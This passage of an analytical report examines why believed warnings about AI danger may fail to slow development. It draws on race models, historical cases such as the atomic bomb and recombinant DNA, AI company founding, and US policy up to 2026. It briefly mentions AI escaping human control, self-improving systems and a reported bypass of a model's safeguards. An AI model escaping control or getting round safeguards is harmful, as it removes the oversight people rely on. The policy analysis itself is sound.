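Tan calls the gap between the two thresholds the "suicide region." If c is 10, s is 0.9 and D is 1,000, the region runs from about 11 to about 122. For a prize of 50, deploying first has an expected value of −65, while letting the rival deploy has an expected value of −100, so each state races to deploy even though it expects a net loss. Doubling D raises the upper threshold to about 233 but leaves the lower one at 11, so a worse catastrophe widens the region without delaying either state.

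In a nuclear standoff, a state that holds its fire can expect to survive, so the prospect of greater destruction makes it more reluctant to strike first. Holding back does not protect a state this way in Tan's model. Tan concludes that even a "warning shot," a limited disaster that proves the danger is real, would not slow the race unless it led governments to change what the players stand to gain or lose.

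A warning about the probability of failure does have some effect in this model. If s falls from 0.9 to 0.7, the lower threshold rises from about 11 to about 14, because an unsafe system brings no prize. The simpler formula leaves out this effect because it counts V and L in full even when a catastrophe follows.

Both calculations depend on strong assumptions. Tan assumes that the follower's rival always deploys at that same moment and just as safely. A real rival might be a year behind, and a year of safety research could matter a great deal. Tan acknowledges a competing model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation, in which mutual restraint is stable if the harm from losing control exceeds the advantage of being first. He replies that their model describes players who have not yet started to race. The central disagreement is whether one side's decision to stop can change what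 the other side does.

The assumption that an extra builder adds no risk is also doubtful. In Gan's model, for example, each lab bears part of the hazard it adds. In the simple formula, suppose replacement is certain but the developer's own work raises the total chance of catastrophe by 3 percentage points. The result is then 20 − 0.03 × 1,000 = −10, so the developer should stop.

Finally, the formula gives p the same value whoever builds. Suppose the developer thinks its own system would have a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival's a 10 percent chance. If replacement is certain, building is better by 20 + (0.10 − 0.05) × 1,000, or 70. If a warning convinces the developer that a catastrophe would be twice as bad, the advantage grows to 120. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium." A frightening warning can therefore speed up a developer that trusts itself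 more than its rivals, as several founders of AI companies have said they do. A developer that thought itself more dangerous than its rivals would draw the opposite conclusion, but few companies are likely to see themselves that way.

### Warnings that rivals distrust

A company may believe its own warning but fail to convince the competitors that would also have to act. The leading company knows its own model best, but it would also benefit if everyone else slowed down, which gives competitors a reason to doubt the warning.

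*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, models two competing labs that each have a private system for detecting danger. Each lab decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. The paper describes a "hysteresis trap," in which labs that fear losing their place in the race set too high a threshold of risk for taking action. Even compelling warnings then fail to produce joint action. A lab can also destroy trust in the evidence it shares by disclosing selectively to make the danger look worse.

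Suspicion of a lab's motives can keep a competitor from acting on its warning. Suppose the competitor initially thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the danger is real. An honest lab would issue a warning only if the danger were real, while a manipulative lab would issue one either way. If the competitor thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the lab is manipulative, the warning raises its estimate of the danger only to 33 percent (0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5)). A competitor that would act only at 50 percent or more does nothing. It would act if it put the chance of manipulation at 25 percent or less, or if it could examine the evidence itself.

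The ICML paper finds that a warning is most credible to a rival that is already close to verifying the evidence. But such a rival has nearly the same technology as the leader, so it also has the best chance of winning if the leader pauses. A company far behind has less to gain from a pause but may be unable to check the evidence.

Actions that involve a sacrifice are more convincing than statements. Anthropic gave up sales when it withheld Mythos from the public, though restricting a product can also make it look impressive. Its offer to join a worldwide pause involved no comparable sacrifice.

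Governments may also doubt warnings because the danger is unfamiliar. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss the idea of AI escaping human control as science fiction, since they have no experience of it and little concrete evidence. States would then underestimate the danger, but war might also become less likely, because a government that doubts the danger has less reason to attack another country's AI program to prevent it.

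Distrust cannot be the whole explanation, since the heads of three competing developers signed the same statement about the risk of extinction from AI. They apparently agree that AI could be catastrophic, but it is harder for one company to persuade another that a particular danger is close enough to justify stopping now.

### Danger as a sign of power

A claim that a model is dangerous usually implies that the model is capable. In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both discussed AI systems that could design and train their successors with little human help. Anthropic called such systems plausible but uncertain, and warned that people might lose control of them. OpenAI predicted them by March 2028 and treated building them as a goal. A defense ministry that read either statement could reasonably conclude that it needed such a system soon.

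A specific warning reveals even more, because it may show rivals how far ahead its author is. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states that race to introduce a powerful military technology and can gain speed by giving up safety. In the model, disclosure reduces competition if it shows that the states are far apart, but leads them to cut safety drastically to win if it shows that they are close.

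Open information can be more dangerous than private information when a slight lead in performance almost guarantees winning the race, but it is safer when a slight lead matters less. This limits the finding in *Racing to the Precipice* that teams take more risks when they know more about where they stand.

*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft of the same work, traces the older finding to two extreme assumptions. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with even the smallest lead is certain to win, and only the winner's system can cause a disaster. The draft relaxes both assumptions and finds that a race becomes more dangerous when the losers' systems contribute more of the risk, partly because teams that are behind take fewer precautions and partly because each team relies on the precautions of others.

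Nobody knows how decisive the AI race is. In Gan's main calculation, a lab a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize, compared with one third if all three are level. A race like that is far from all-or-nothing, which suggests openness would do more good than harm. But governments that expect the first superintelligence to bring military dominance believe the race is very decisive, and they will act on that belief even if it is wrong.

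People may also take more risks when they learn that they are behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports this effect among human participants, although the experiment's stakes were much lower than those of a real race.

How much a warning pushes competitors to hurry therefore depends partly on its content. If a company announces that its newest model can break into well-defended networks, rivals learn that this is possible and that they may be behind. They have much less reason to hurry if the company instead shows that a training method everyone uses makes models deceptive, because each developer learns about a fault in its own systems and nobody gains a lead.

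### The developers who carry on

A warning that persuades most developers can still fail to stop development. If each of five developers independently has an 80 percent chance of heeding a warning, the chance that at least one continues is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. With ten developers, it is about 89 percent. Even if each of the five had a 95 percent chance of heeding the warning, there would be about a 23 percent chance that at least one continued.

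Real developers do not decide independently. They see much of the same evidence and hire from the same pool of researchers, so a warning may persuade all of them or none. If their decisions always matched, the chance that anyone continued would be only 20 percent. Competition makes it more likely that someone continues, because each developer that stops leaves more customers, researchers and money for the rest. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon just after Anthropic's exclusion showed how quickly a replacement can appear, although that dispute was about how AI is used, not whether to build it.

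Those who keep building after a warning will tend to be the ones who believed it least. In 2016, Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a related problem they called the "unilateralist's curse." When any member of a group can take an action that affects everyone, the most optimistic member decides for the whole group, and that member is especially likely to be wrong.

Suppose that building a certain system would have a value of −1, a net harm, and that five well-meaning developers independently estimate that value with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1. Each developer has a 16 percent chance of wrongly concluding that the system would do good. The chance that at least one of the five makes this mistake and builds the system is about 58 percent, even if none of them is greedy or reckless. They could avoid the mistake by following the group's combined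 judgment, but a company that thinks its competitors are wrong has little reason to defer to them.

Tan uses the same term for developers who rush because each believes that only it can be trusted with AGI. If the people who keep building are just the less worried developers, they should be skeptics, but if the saviour premium drives them, they should take the danger seriously and be very confident in themselves. The signatures on the 2023 statement fit the saviour premium better, at least for the heads of the leading companies.

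Selection may matter more inside companies. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024 after both of its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. If the most worried employees leave, a company can become less cautious even if nobody who stays changes their mind. Two resignations are too few to tell how common this is, and some worried employees stay because they think they can do more good from inside.

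### The missing premise about who is safer

Even a warning that every developer and official believed would not tell them who should build frontier AI. It supports a particular arrangement only together with another premise:

| Added premise | What the warning then supports |
|---|---|
| A government would be more careful than the companies | State control |
| The most careful company is safer than whoever would replace it | That company continues, with precautions |
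| Competition causes most of the danger | A common rule for all developers |
| Nobody can yet build such a system safely | A ban or a long delay |

The AI Futures Project, for example, is known for a 2025 report that predicted dire outcomes from AI. In July 2026 it called for delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Gan used the group's illustrative risk figure to show the value of a common rule. Daalder's case for state ownership also depended on the claim that a public body would handle the danger better.

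A stronger warning can widen the disagreement between people with different premises. Suppose one official thinks a state project would be 2 percentage points less likely than the companies to cause a catastrophe. If the catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm, that official thinks choosing the state reduces expected harm by 20 units. If a new warning raises the harm to 10,000 units, the reduction becomes 200. For a second official, who thinks the companies are 2 points safer, the case for the companies grows by the same amount. Both believe the warning, and it makes each more determined to oppose the other's plan.

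A real disaster caused by AI could also become a reason to build more of it. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It*, a book that argues for halting frontier AI, describes a hypothetical terrorist who uses AI to make a biological weapon. AI companies might respond that the world urgently needs better AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked a model into helping, the companies might say that a smarter model would have noticed the trick.

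The website compares this with COVID-19. Some biosecurity experts had already worried about gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Scientists could not rule out that the pandemic began with a laboratory accident. Even so, by August 2025 such research continued largely unrestricted around the world, although the US government seemed inclined to stop funding it. The attacks of September 11, 2001 prompted a much larger response, but part of it was directed at Iraq, whose government had little to do with them. Some US officials already wanted to overthrow that government and used the attacks as their opportunity.

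If these comparisons hold, people who have a plan ready before a shock strongly influence what changes afterward. Officials who already favor nationalization might use an AI accident to justify a government takeover, while officials who mainly fear China might use the same accident to justify a faster program.

### When a warning can work

A believed warning is most likely to slow a developer if stopping will cause others to stop too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies this using a model of two firms that advance their technology until each decides to stop for good. Development carries a risk of disaster that would end both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, they keep earning from what they have built and face no further risk.

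If each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point at which

disaster rate = growth rate of a firm's profits if it advances alone

If advancing alone would increase a firm's profits by 20 percent a year, both firms will have stopped by the time the risk of disaster reaches 20 percent a year. A warning that raises their shared estimate of the risk from 10 to 20 percent can therefore end the race. The size of the danger matters again because a firm that stops no longer leaves its rival racing alone. But 20 percent a year is still an appalling risk, which the firms accept because they weigh their own profits and not the harm to everyone else.

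Slow or unreliable monitoring weakens this result. If a firm learns too late that its rival has stopped, both may race forever, which makes disaster certain. Each firm may also suspect that the other is the kind that never stops. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is intermediate, the firms may either stop immediately or race to the end, depending on what they expect of each other. When trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

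Better monitoring can even do harm at first. A firm that can quickly confirm that its rival has stopped may wait for that confirmation before stopping itself, and if both firms wait, neither stops. Very fast detection solves this problem. Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) sums up the lesson as "trust, but verify" in his newsletter, *Import AI 468*, and compares it with nuclear arms control. Anthropic would benefit from a system that also slowed its competitors, but the case for verification does not depend on the company's motives.

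Inspectors would need to confirm that developers had stopped, since just knowing how far they had progressed could backfire. Tan expects reliable monitoring to reduce the pressure to race while the rival is clearly years from success. Near the end of the race, however, a state that learned its rival was about to deploy AGI might rush to deploy an unsafe system of its own.

Binding rules could directly reduce the chance that another developer replaces one that stops. In the first table, at a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, lowering the chance of replacement from 99 to 50 percent would turn a gain of 18.9 from building into a loss of 35. The rules would have to cover every developer able to take over the work. An American law would do little if a Chinese company that was nearly as advanced could continue.

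A voluntary promise is weaker because each developer still has a reason to break it. In Gan's model, a lab that had agreed to the best common pace would gain by speeding up again. A lab might therefore break its promise even if it believed the warning that led to it.

Tan suggests two rules that would change the payoffs. One would require a developer to deposit a large sum before deployment and forfeit it if it deployed without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster followed. For developers' choices to match what is best for both players, the deposit would have to be twice each player's loss from a catastrophe. No company or state could afford that for a global disaster, but a smaller deposit would still discourage some unsafe deployments.

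The other rule would require the winner to share the prize with the loser. With the figures used for the suicide region, the loser would have to receive about 48 percent before the race stopped causing premature deployment. That is a lot to ask of a winner, especially one that expects to become powerful enough to ignore the agreement.

A warning is also more likely to stop a developer that has few rivals. Suppose each rival has an even chance of continuing after the developer stops, and the chance of catastrophe is 30 percent. With one rival, r is 0.5 and building is worse than stopping by 135, using the figures in the first table. With four independent rivals, r rises to about 0.94 and building becomes very slightly better than stopping, so the developer builds even though it believes the same warning.

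Models of races between firms give other reasons to prefer a small number of developers. If there were only one, and it had an 80 percent chance of heeding a warning, the chance that work continued would fall from 67 to 20 percent. But the decision would then depend on one organization's judgment. If that organization were a national project meant to beat China, its leaders could give the same reason for continuing that the companies give now.

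## What warnings did in earlier cases

Mathematical models can explain why a warning might fail even when people believe it, but only historical cases can show what governments and companies have done after hearing one. Some evidence comes from the atomic bomb, genetic engineering in the 1970s, and the founding of today's AI companies. In each case, experts warned of a grave danger while the technology was still new, and some of them then helped to build it.

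### The letter about a German bomb

Chemists in Berlin discovered at the end of 1938 that uranium atoms can split. Each split releases energy and a few neutrons, which can split more atoms, so physicists soon saw that a chain reaction might be used to generate power or build a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled to the United States, feared that Germany would build a bomb first. He helped Albert Einstein draft a letter to President Roosevelt, dated August 2, 1939. According to the Department of Energy's *Einstein's Letter*, Einstein wrote that "extremely powerful bombs" were conceivable and that he believed the German government was supporting the research. He urged the US government to support such research too.

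Einstein and Szilard asked for regular contact between the government and the physicists, money for experiments, and a supply of uranium ore. They did not ask the state to take over the work. In 1940 Einstein expressed interest in a nonprofit organization that could raise money from public or private sources.

The economist Alexander Sachs brought the letter to Roosevelt on October 11. Eight days later, Roosevelt (1939) wrote in *President Roosevelt's response to Dr. Einstein* that he had convened a board to investigate, with members from the Bureau of Standards, the Army and the Navy. The board, known as the Uranium Committee, recommended buying four tons of graphite and fifty tons of uranium oxide. The government's first payment, in February 1940, was $6,000. Gosling (2010) writes in *The Manhattan Project*, an official history, that private foundations paid for most of the research in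 1939 and 1940, which took place in university laboratories.

State control grew in June 1940, as France was falling to Germany. Roosevelt approved a National Defense Research Committee under Vannevar Bush, a science administrator, and Bush took charge of the Uranium Committee. Bush removed its military members, stopped the publication of uranium research and barred foreign-born scientists from membership. The ban excluded Szilard and two other Hungarian refugees, Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller, within a year of their raising the alarm. All three had attended the committee's first meeting, according to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*.

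The work still moved slowly. In a May 1941 review, the National Academy of Sciences concluded that a bomb could not be ready before 1945. In a second review in July, it supported more research but promised no immediate applications.

### What the British report added

A few days after the second review, Bush received a draft report from the MAUD Committee, which the British government had set up to study whether a nuclear weapon was possible. The committee concluded that about ten kilograms of purified uranium-235, the rare form of the metal that splits most easily, would produce an enormous explosion. It also concluded that existing aircraft could carry the bomb and that it could be ready in about two years.

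The key finding was that a mass of purified uranium-235 could sustain a chain reaction with fast neutrons. With slow neutrons, the metal might blow apart before much of it had split. The American review in May had discussed a bomb only in terms of slow neutrons.

The Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report* attributes the British report's influence to its specific plans and its authors' high standing with Bush and Roosevelt. The report could still have been ignored. The Australian physicist Mark Oliphant flew to Washington because the British had heard nothing back, and found that Lyman Briggs, head of the Uranium Committee, had locked the British papers in his safe. According to the Nuclear Museum, Oliphant then turned to the physicist Ernest Lawrence, who helped get his message to Bush.

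Bush saw Roosevelt on October 9, 1941. The president told him to find out whether a bomb could be built and what it would cost, but not to begin production without further permission. An American committee estimated in November that separating enough uranium-235 would cost $50–100 million. The Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb* dates Roosevelt's handwritten approval to January 19, 1942, almost two and a half years after Einstein signed his letter and six weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor. The Army took over the project later in 1942. At its peak, the project employed about 130,000 people.

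Historians disagree about how much of this the letter caused. Wellerstein (2014), in *A bomb without Einstein?*, doubts that the outcome would have been very different without it. He notes that Roosevelt had already heard about fission, and that by early 1941 the Uranium Committee had failed to persuade the government's science administrators that a bomb was worth building. He gives much more credit to the MAUD Committee and Oliphant. The Nuclear Museum maintains that the letter was vital, and Einstein partly agreed. In *Einstein's Second Letter to President Roosevelt* (1945), he credited Roosevelt's response to the first letter with starting the government's work in the field.

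People disagree about the letter's influence partly because they have different outcomes in mind. It clearly led to the first committee, but the decision to build a bomb owed more to the British findings and to America's entry into the war. Wellerstein explains that people came to exaggerate the letter's role because the government inserted copies into many early editions of its public report on the bomb after the war. The government did this because the support of a famous pacifist helped to justify the project.

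Roosevelt learned from the letter that an atomic bomb might be possible. The MAUD Committee then told him roughly how to build one and how long it would take. Such detail also persuades enemies. The Department of Energy thinks Soviet intelligence probably first learned of the bomb program through British discussions of the MAUD report.

The fear of a German bomb, which prompted the American project, was mistaken. German scientists did study fission, but they were little closer to a bomb at the end of the war than at the beginning, and the Allies did not learn this until an intelligence mission in 1944. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour* quotes Einstein as saying that if he had known the Germans would fail, he "would have never lifted a finger." By 1944 the American project no longer depended on having a German rival. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left when he learned there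 was no German bomb to deter, but nearly everyone else stayed.

### A warning to the bomb's owner

In June 1945, a month after Germany surrendered, seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory sent the War Department a warning. James Franck, a refugee from Germany, led the group, which included Szilard. Their report, now called the Franck Report, argued that other countries would soon learn to make atomic bombs, and that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for an agreement to control these weapons. The group wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb first in a desert or on a barren island, in front of observers from many countries.

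Four senior scientists who advised the government, including Lawrence and J. Robert Oppenheimer, concluded that no technical demonstration would persuade Japan to surrender. On June 21, the committee advising President Truman on the bomb recommended using it as soon as possible, without warning, against a war plant surrounded by other buildings. The first bomb fell on Hiroshima on August 6.

The Franck group correctly predicted that the American nuclear monopoly would be short, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. But the forecast concerned the years after the war, and the officials who read it were trying to end the war without invading Japan. The scientists also had little bargaining power because they did not own the bomb, secrecy kept them from appealing to the public, and the Army no longer needed the Chicago laboratory to finish the weapon. Their failure to persuade officials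 is some evidence that experts have less influence over a state project once the hardest technical work is done, although officials might have rejected the same advice in peacetime.

After Hiroshima the scientists could speak publicly, and they had more success. Many of them campaigned against a bill that would have given the military a large role in running atomic energy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put a civilian commission in charge, which was closer to what they wanted. But it also created a government monopoly on nuclear fuel and imposed strict secrecy, which many scientists disliked. The discovery of a Soviet spy ring in Canada early that year had strengthened the case in Congress for secrecy.

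The Act's "Restricted Data" rule covered all information about making atomic weapons, producing their fuel or using that fuel for power. According to Physics World, Wellerstein points out that officials could read the rule as making such information secret from the moment anyone, anywhere, thought of it.

The monopoly applied only inside the United States. The Act cut off most nuclear cooperation with Britain, whose scientists had worked on the wartime project. Britain then decided to build its own bomb and tested one in 1952. The Act was meant to keep the knowledge in a few hands, but it gave Britain a reason to develop the bomb independently. British leaders also wanted the prestige and independence that a bomb would bring, so they might have built one anyway.

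### Biologists who asked for a pause

The scientists who warned about recombinant DNA were doing the research themselves. In 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen showed that they could cut a piece of DNA from one organism, join it to a small ring of bacterial DNA and have bacteria copy the result. Other biologists worried that someone might accidentally give a common gut bacterium a gene for a toxin, antibiotic resistance or cancer.

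In July 1974, a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off the experiments that seemed most dangerous until they understood the risks better. Boyer and Cohen both signed it. The group also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the American work, to write rules for the other experiments.

About 150 people, mostly scientists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference center in California. They agreed to resume most of the research, with stricter precautions for experiments that might be more dangerous, and to keep postponing the riskiest ones. An NIH committee met immediately afterward and spent a year turning these ideas into guidelines, which the agency issued in June 1976. Laboratories had to contain their experiments, using measures that ranged from ordinary good practice to sealed rooms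 like those used for deadly viruses. For some experiments they also had to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory.

A university that broke the rules could lose its federal grants, but this penalty didn't apply to private companies that took no federal money. Congress considered several bills that would have extended the rules to industry, but passed none. Some local governments went further than the NIH. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT, halted some of the work until early 1977.

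The researchers therefore kept control of their laboratories but accepted rules on how they worked. This was possible partly because they had one main source of money, and partly because the pause was short and left them plenty of other experiments to do. The NIH began relaxing its rules in 1979, after several years of work had produced no known harm.

### Who gained in the race for human insulin

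Boyer and the investor Robert Swanson founded Genentech in April 1976, two months before the guidelines appeared. Diabetics then injected insulin from pigs and cattle. Three groups were trying to make bacteria produce human insulin: Genentech, a team at Harvard and a team at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF).

The two university teams copied natural genes, starting with the rat gene for insulin. The guidelines required much stricter containment for work with natural human DNA than most laboratories had. Genentech's partners, Arthur Riggs and Keiichi Itakura of the City of Hope medical center, assembled genes from chemicals instead. A synthetic gene could not contain unknown human or viral DNA, so the strictest rules did not apply. The Washington Times recounts that the group made bacteria produce the human hormone somatostatin in 1977 and insulin in 1978.

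The rules did slow Genentech's competitors. On March 1, 1977, the UCSF team learned that it had broken the guidelines by using a ring of bacterial DNA that had only provisional approval. The team said it had destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved version, and it announced the copied rat gene in May. The Harvard team had no laboratory secure enough for human insulin genes, so in September 1978 it traveled to a British military research site at Porton Down. Genentech announced its success that month.

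But Genentech had other advantages. Riggs and Itakura had planned to synthesize the somatostatin gene before they worked with the company, and the NIH had refused them a grant. Their method also suited small proteins. Each amino acid takes three DNA letters to specify, so somatostatin, with 14 amino acids, needs 42 letters, and insulin, with 51, needs 153. Chemists in the 1970s could assemble genes of that size, so they did not need scarce human tissue to copy them from.

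Genentech also focused its small staff on a single product and signed a contract with Eli Lilly, the leading American insulin maker. The Harvard team found in Britain that rat DNA had contaminated its samples. Even without the guidelines, the team might have needed several more months.

Klee, a commentator on biotechnology, stresses that scientific bodies and city governments were trying to restrict the technology when Genentech was a tiny company, and he thinks the restrictions burdened it. They may have frightened some investors, but the restrictions he names applied in the university towns of Cambridge and Berkeley, and Genentech opened its own laboratory in South San Francisco. The guidelines did cover some of the company's early experiments, which took place at UCSF and City of Hope, because both institutions took federal money.

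The guidelines therefore seem to have increased Genentech's lead, but they did not create its winning method. A warning from scientists had led to rules attached to public funding, which restricted universities more than they restricted a company that one of the warning's signatories had helped to found. This is evidence for rules that cover everyone who can do the work.

### Founders who feared what they were building

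Some founders and funders of the leading AI companies already believed that powerful AI could be catastrophic. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind in London in 2010. Legg had written about the dangers of machine superintelligence in his doctoral thesis, and he and Hassabis wanted to build general AI carefully. Early investors included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had become one of the main donors to research on AI risk. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and promised to set up an ethics board. DeepMind's leaders later spent years negotiating for more independence from Google, but the talks failed in 2021.

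DeepMind's progress then helped lead to the founding of OpenAI. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, drawn mostly from a later lawsuit, includes a May 25, 2015 email from Sam Altman to Elon Musk. Altman wrote that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not." If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first." He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, the start-up investment firm he then ran.

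In June, Altman suggested that a foundation should own the technology and that five people should decide how to use it for the good of the world whenever the answer was not obvious. The five would be himself, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires. To reduce conflicts of interest, he also proposed paying researchers in shares that did not depend on what they built. In November, he planned bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. Altman was trying to settle who would control such decisions before there was any technology to release.

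Competition affected these plans at once. Musk told his partners to announce $1 billion in funding, because $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. On the day OpenAI launched in December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's staff. The next day, OpenAI's leaders raised founding salaries from $175,000 to $275,000. Two months later, Musk complained that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and predicted that it would be very bad for the world if DeepMind won.

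In January 2016, within a month of OpenAI starting work, a critic warned Musk that giving AI research away might make AI more dangerous. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research chief, replied that the company should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment.

They also began to distrust each other. In 2017, while they were discussing a for-profit company, Sutskever wrote to Musk that he too feared Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship," according to Tech Emails. He also objected that the proposed structure could give Musk the same power. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018. The next year OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary and Microsoft invested $1 billion in it.

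Both sides in the lawsuit chose which emails to publish, so the collection may leave out discussions that would change a reader's conclusions. For example, Fortune (2024) reports that OpenAI released some emails to show that Musk had backed its plan to become a business and had urged it to raise "billions." But the founders wrote the 2015 messages years before anyone sued, which makes them good evidence of what the founders told each other at the time.

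Musk's lawyers argued at trial that OpenAI's leaders had enriched themselves and failed to give safety the priority its founding charter required (Bloomberg Government, *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*). After three weeks of testimony, the jury deliberated for only two hours before rejecting Musk's claims (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The jurors found that he had sued too late, so they never had to decide whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission (Michigan Public, 2026).

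Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started the company in 2021, with the stated purpose of developing advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. Tallinn led its first large funding round. By then, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all received support from people who feared the technology, and they were competing for researchers and computing power.

### Did they speed up the race?

Critics say these founders increased the danger by adding well-funded competitors. The salary increases in 2015 show that OpenAI and DeepMind were bidding against each other from the start. In 2020, OpenAI researchers, including several who later founded Anthropic, published evidence that language models improve predictably with more data and computing power. This gave every competitor a reason to buy more chips. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google rushed to build a rival chatbot,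 and in April 2023 it merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory.

Defenders reply that somebody would have built these systems anyway, so it's better to have cautious people at the frontier. Those people can study the most capable models directly, develop methods that other companies copy and give governments informed warnings. Anthropic had a working version of its chatbot Claude in 2022 but held it back, partly to avoid speeding up the race. In 2023 it published a policy that called for stronger safeguards on more capable models, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published policies of their own.

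Some AI safety research has also helped companies sell AI. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind jointly developed a way to train AI systems on people's judgments about which of two behaviors is better. They wanted a safe way to give AI goals that are hard to write down. The method later made chatbots much more helpful and polite, which made them much easier to sell.

Deciding who is right requires knowing how much the founders sped up AI and how much safety research would have happened without them. Suppose a dangerous system would have arrived thirteen years after 2015, but OpenAI and its successors shortened that to ten. If safety knowledge grows by one unit a year with them, the world has ten units when the system arrives. Without them, it would have more than ten units by year thirteen if other developers produced more than about 0.77 units a year (10 ÷ 13). These numbers are invented,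 and nobody can measure the real ones.

Google makes the estimate especially hard. Its researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and Google had the money and chips to build large ones. Without OpenAI, it might have moved almost as quickly, or kept its chatbots private for years to protect its search business. The staff of OpenAI and Anthropic would have worked elsewhere, perhaps making another company more careful or more capable. There is also no final result to compare, because the feared catastrophe has not happened.

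The evidence about the earlier cases is better than the evidence about the leading AI developers. Historians can compare what American officials did before and after the MAUD report, and they can compare three teams that pursued insulin under the same guidelines with different methods. No similar group of AI developers started at the same time with the same resources but without founders who feared the technology. Without that comparison, the claim that the leading developers made catastrophe more or less likely overall is not well supported, although the claim that they sped up competition is.

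### A rival, a method or a technology

Einstein and Szilard warned mainly about a rival, and their government responded by supporting the same work. Because the biologists warned about a method, their colleagues could respond by changing how they worked. Most of the same laboratories therefore continued under new rules, alongside companies that the rules did not bind.

The founders of the AI companies feared a technology that anyone might build. Such a warning leaves open who should act, and the founders chose to build the technology themselves. Altman's first email to Musk shows how fear of a technology can become fear of a rival. Because he believed that nobody could stop AI and that someone would certainly replace a developer who held back, the remaining question was whether Google should build it first.

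Three cases can't establish a general law, and these differed in important ways. The United States was preparing for a world war in 1940, the biologists depended on one public agency for money, and AI's founders had access to private fortunes. People also remember these warnings because the technologies succeeded. If everyone had heeded a warning and abandoned an idea early, there would be much less history to study.

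## What warnings changed in US policy from 2023 to 2026

The scientists who wrote to Roosevelt warned about a bomb that nobody had built, whereas the warnings US officials have heard since 2023 were about AI systems already in use or close to it, and often came from the people building them. The table lists each warning or incident with what officials did next, but this order of events does not mean that one caused the other.

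| Warning or incident | What US officials did next | Who decided on releases | Reporting and access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letters, March and May 2023 | President Biden's executive order, October 2023 | Companies | Compulsory reports on large training runs, until January 2025 |
| Anthropic withholds Mythos, April 2026 | President Trump's executive order, June 2026 | Companies | Voluntary government access for 30 days before release |
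| Reported way around Fable 5's safeguards, June 2026 | Export control directive | The government, for part of June | No new duty |
| AI agents breach outside companies, and AI employees publish a letter, July 2026 | No binding rule, though officials were considering compulsory incident reports by October | Companies | No change |
| Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic, September 2026 | A Pentagon official rejects his warning, and members of Congress promote bills | Companies | No change |
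| Dario Amodei's essay, September 2026 | White House accord, then the Super Intelligence Force | Companies | Voluntary audits |
| Reports of alarm among OpenAI and Anthropic staff, November 2026 | Senators call for safeguards or a pause | Companies | No change by early December |

None of these episodes gave the government ownership of a developer or put officials in charge of its daily work.

### Compulsory reports for less than fifteen months

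In March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories refused, the signatories wanted governments to impose the pause. The leading developers did not pause. In May, the heads of three of them signed the one-sentence statement on extinction.

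Biden's October executive order required companies to give officials advance notice of their largest training runs, and the Commerce Department's export control bureau then began work on regular reporting rules, according to The Cairo Review. The signatories of the March letter had asked for a halt, but under the order, a company that reported its plans and test results could still train and release what it liked.

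After winning the election, President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI in January 2025, although nobody had shown that the danger had decreased. He could do this because a duty based on an executive order lasts only as long as the president wants it.

It is also hard to tell how much the letters influenced the order. ChatGPT's success alarmed researchers and officials at about the same time, so officials might have acted without any letter. The order reflected the signatories' main concern in one respect, because it required the results of tests for dangerous abilities. A government that cared only about jobs or privacy would have had little reason to ask for those results.

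### Mythos and the June order

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic revealed that Mythos had found security flaws that had gone undetected in widely used software for nearly two decades. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the announcement prompted the Trump administration to take on an unprecedented role as the industry's gatekeeper.

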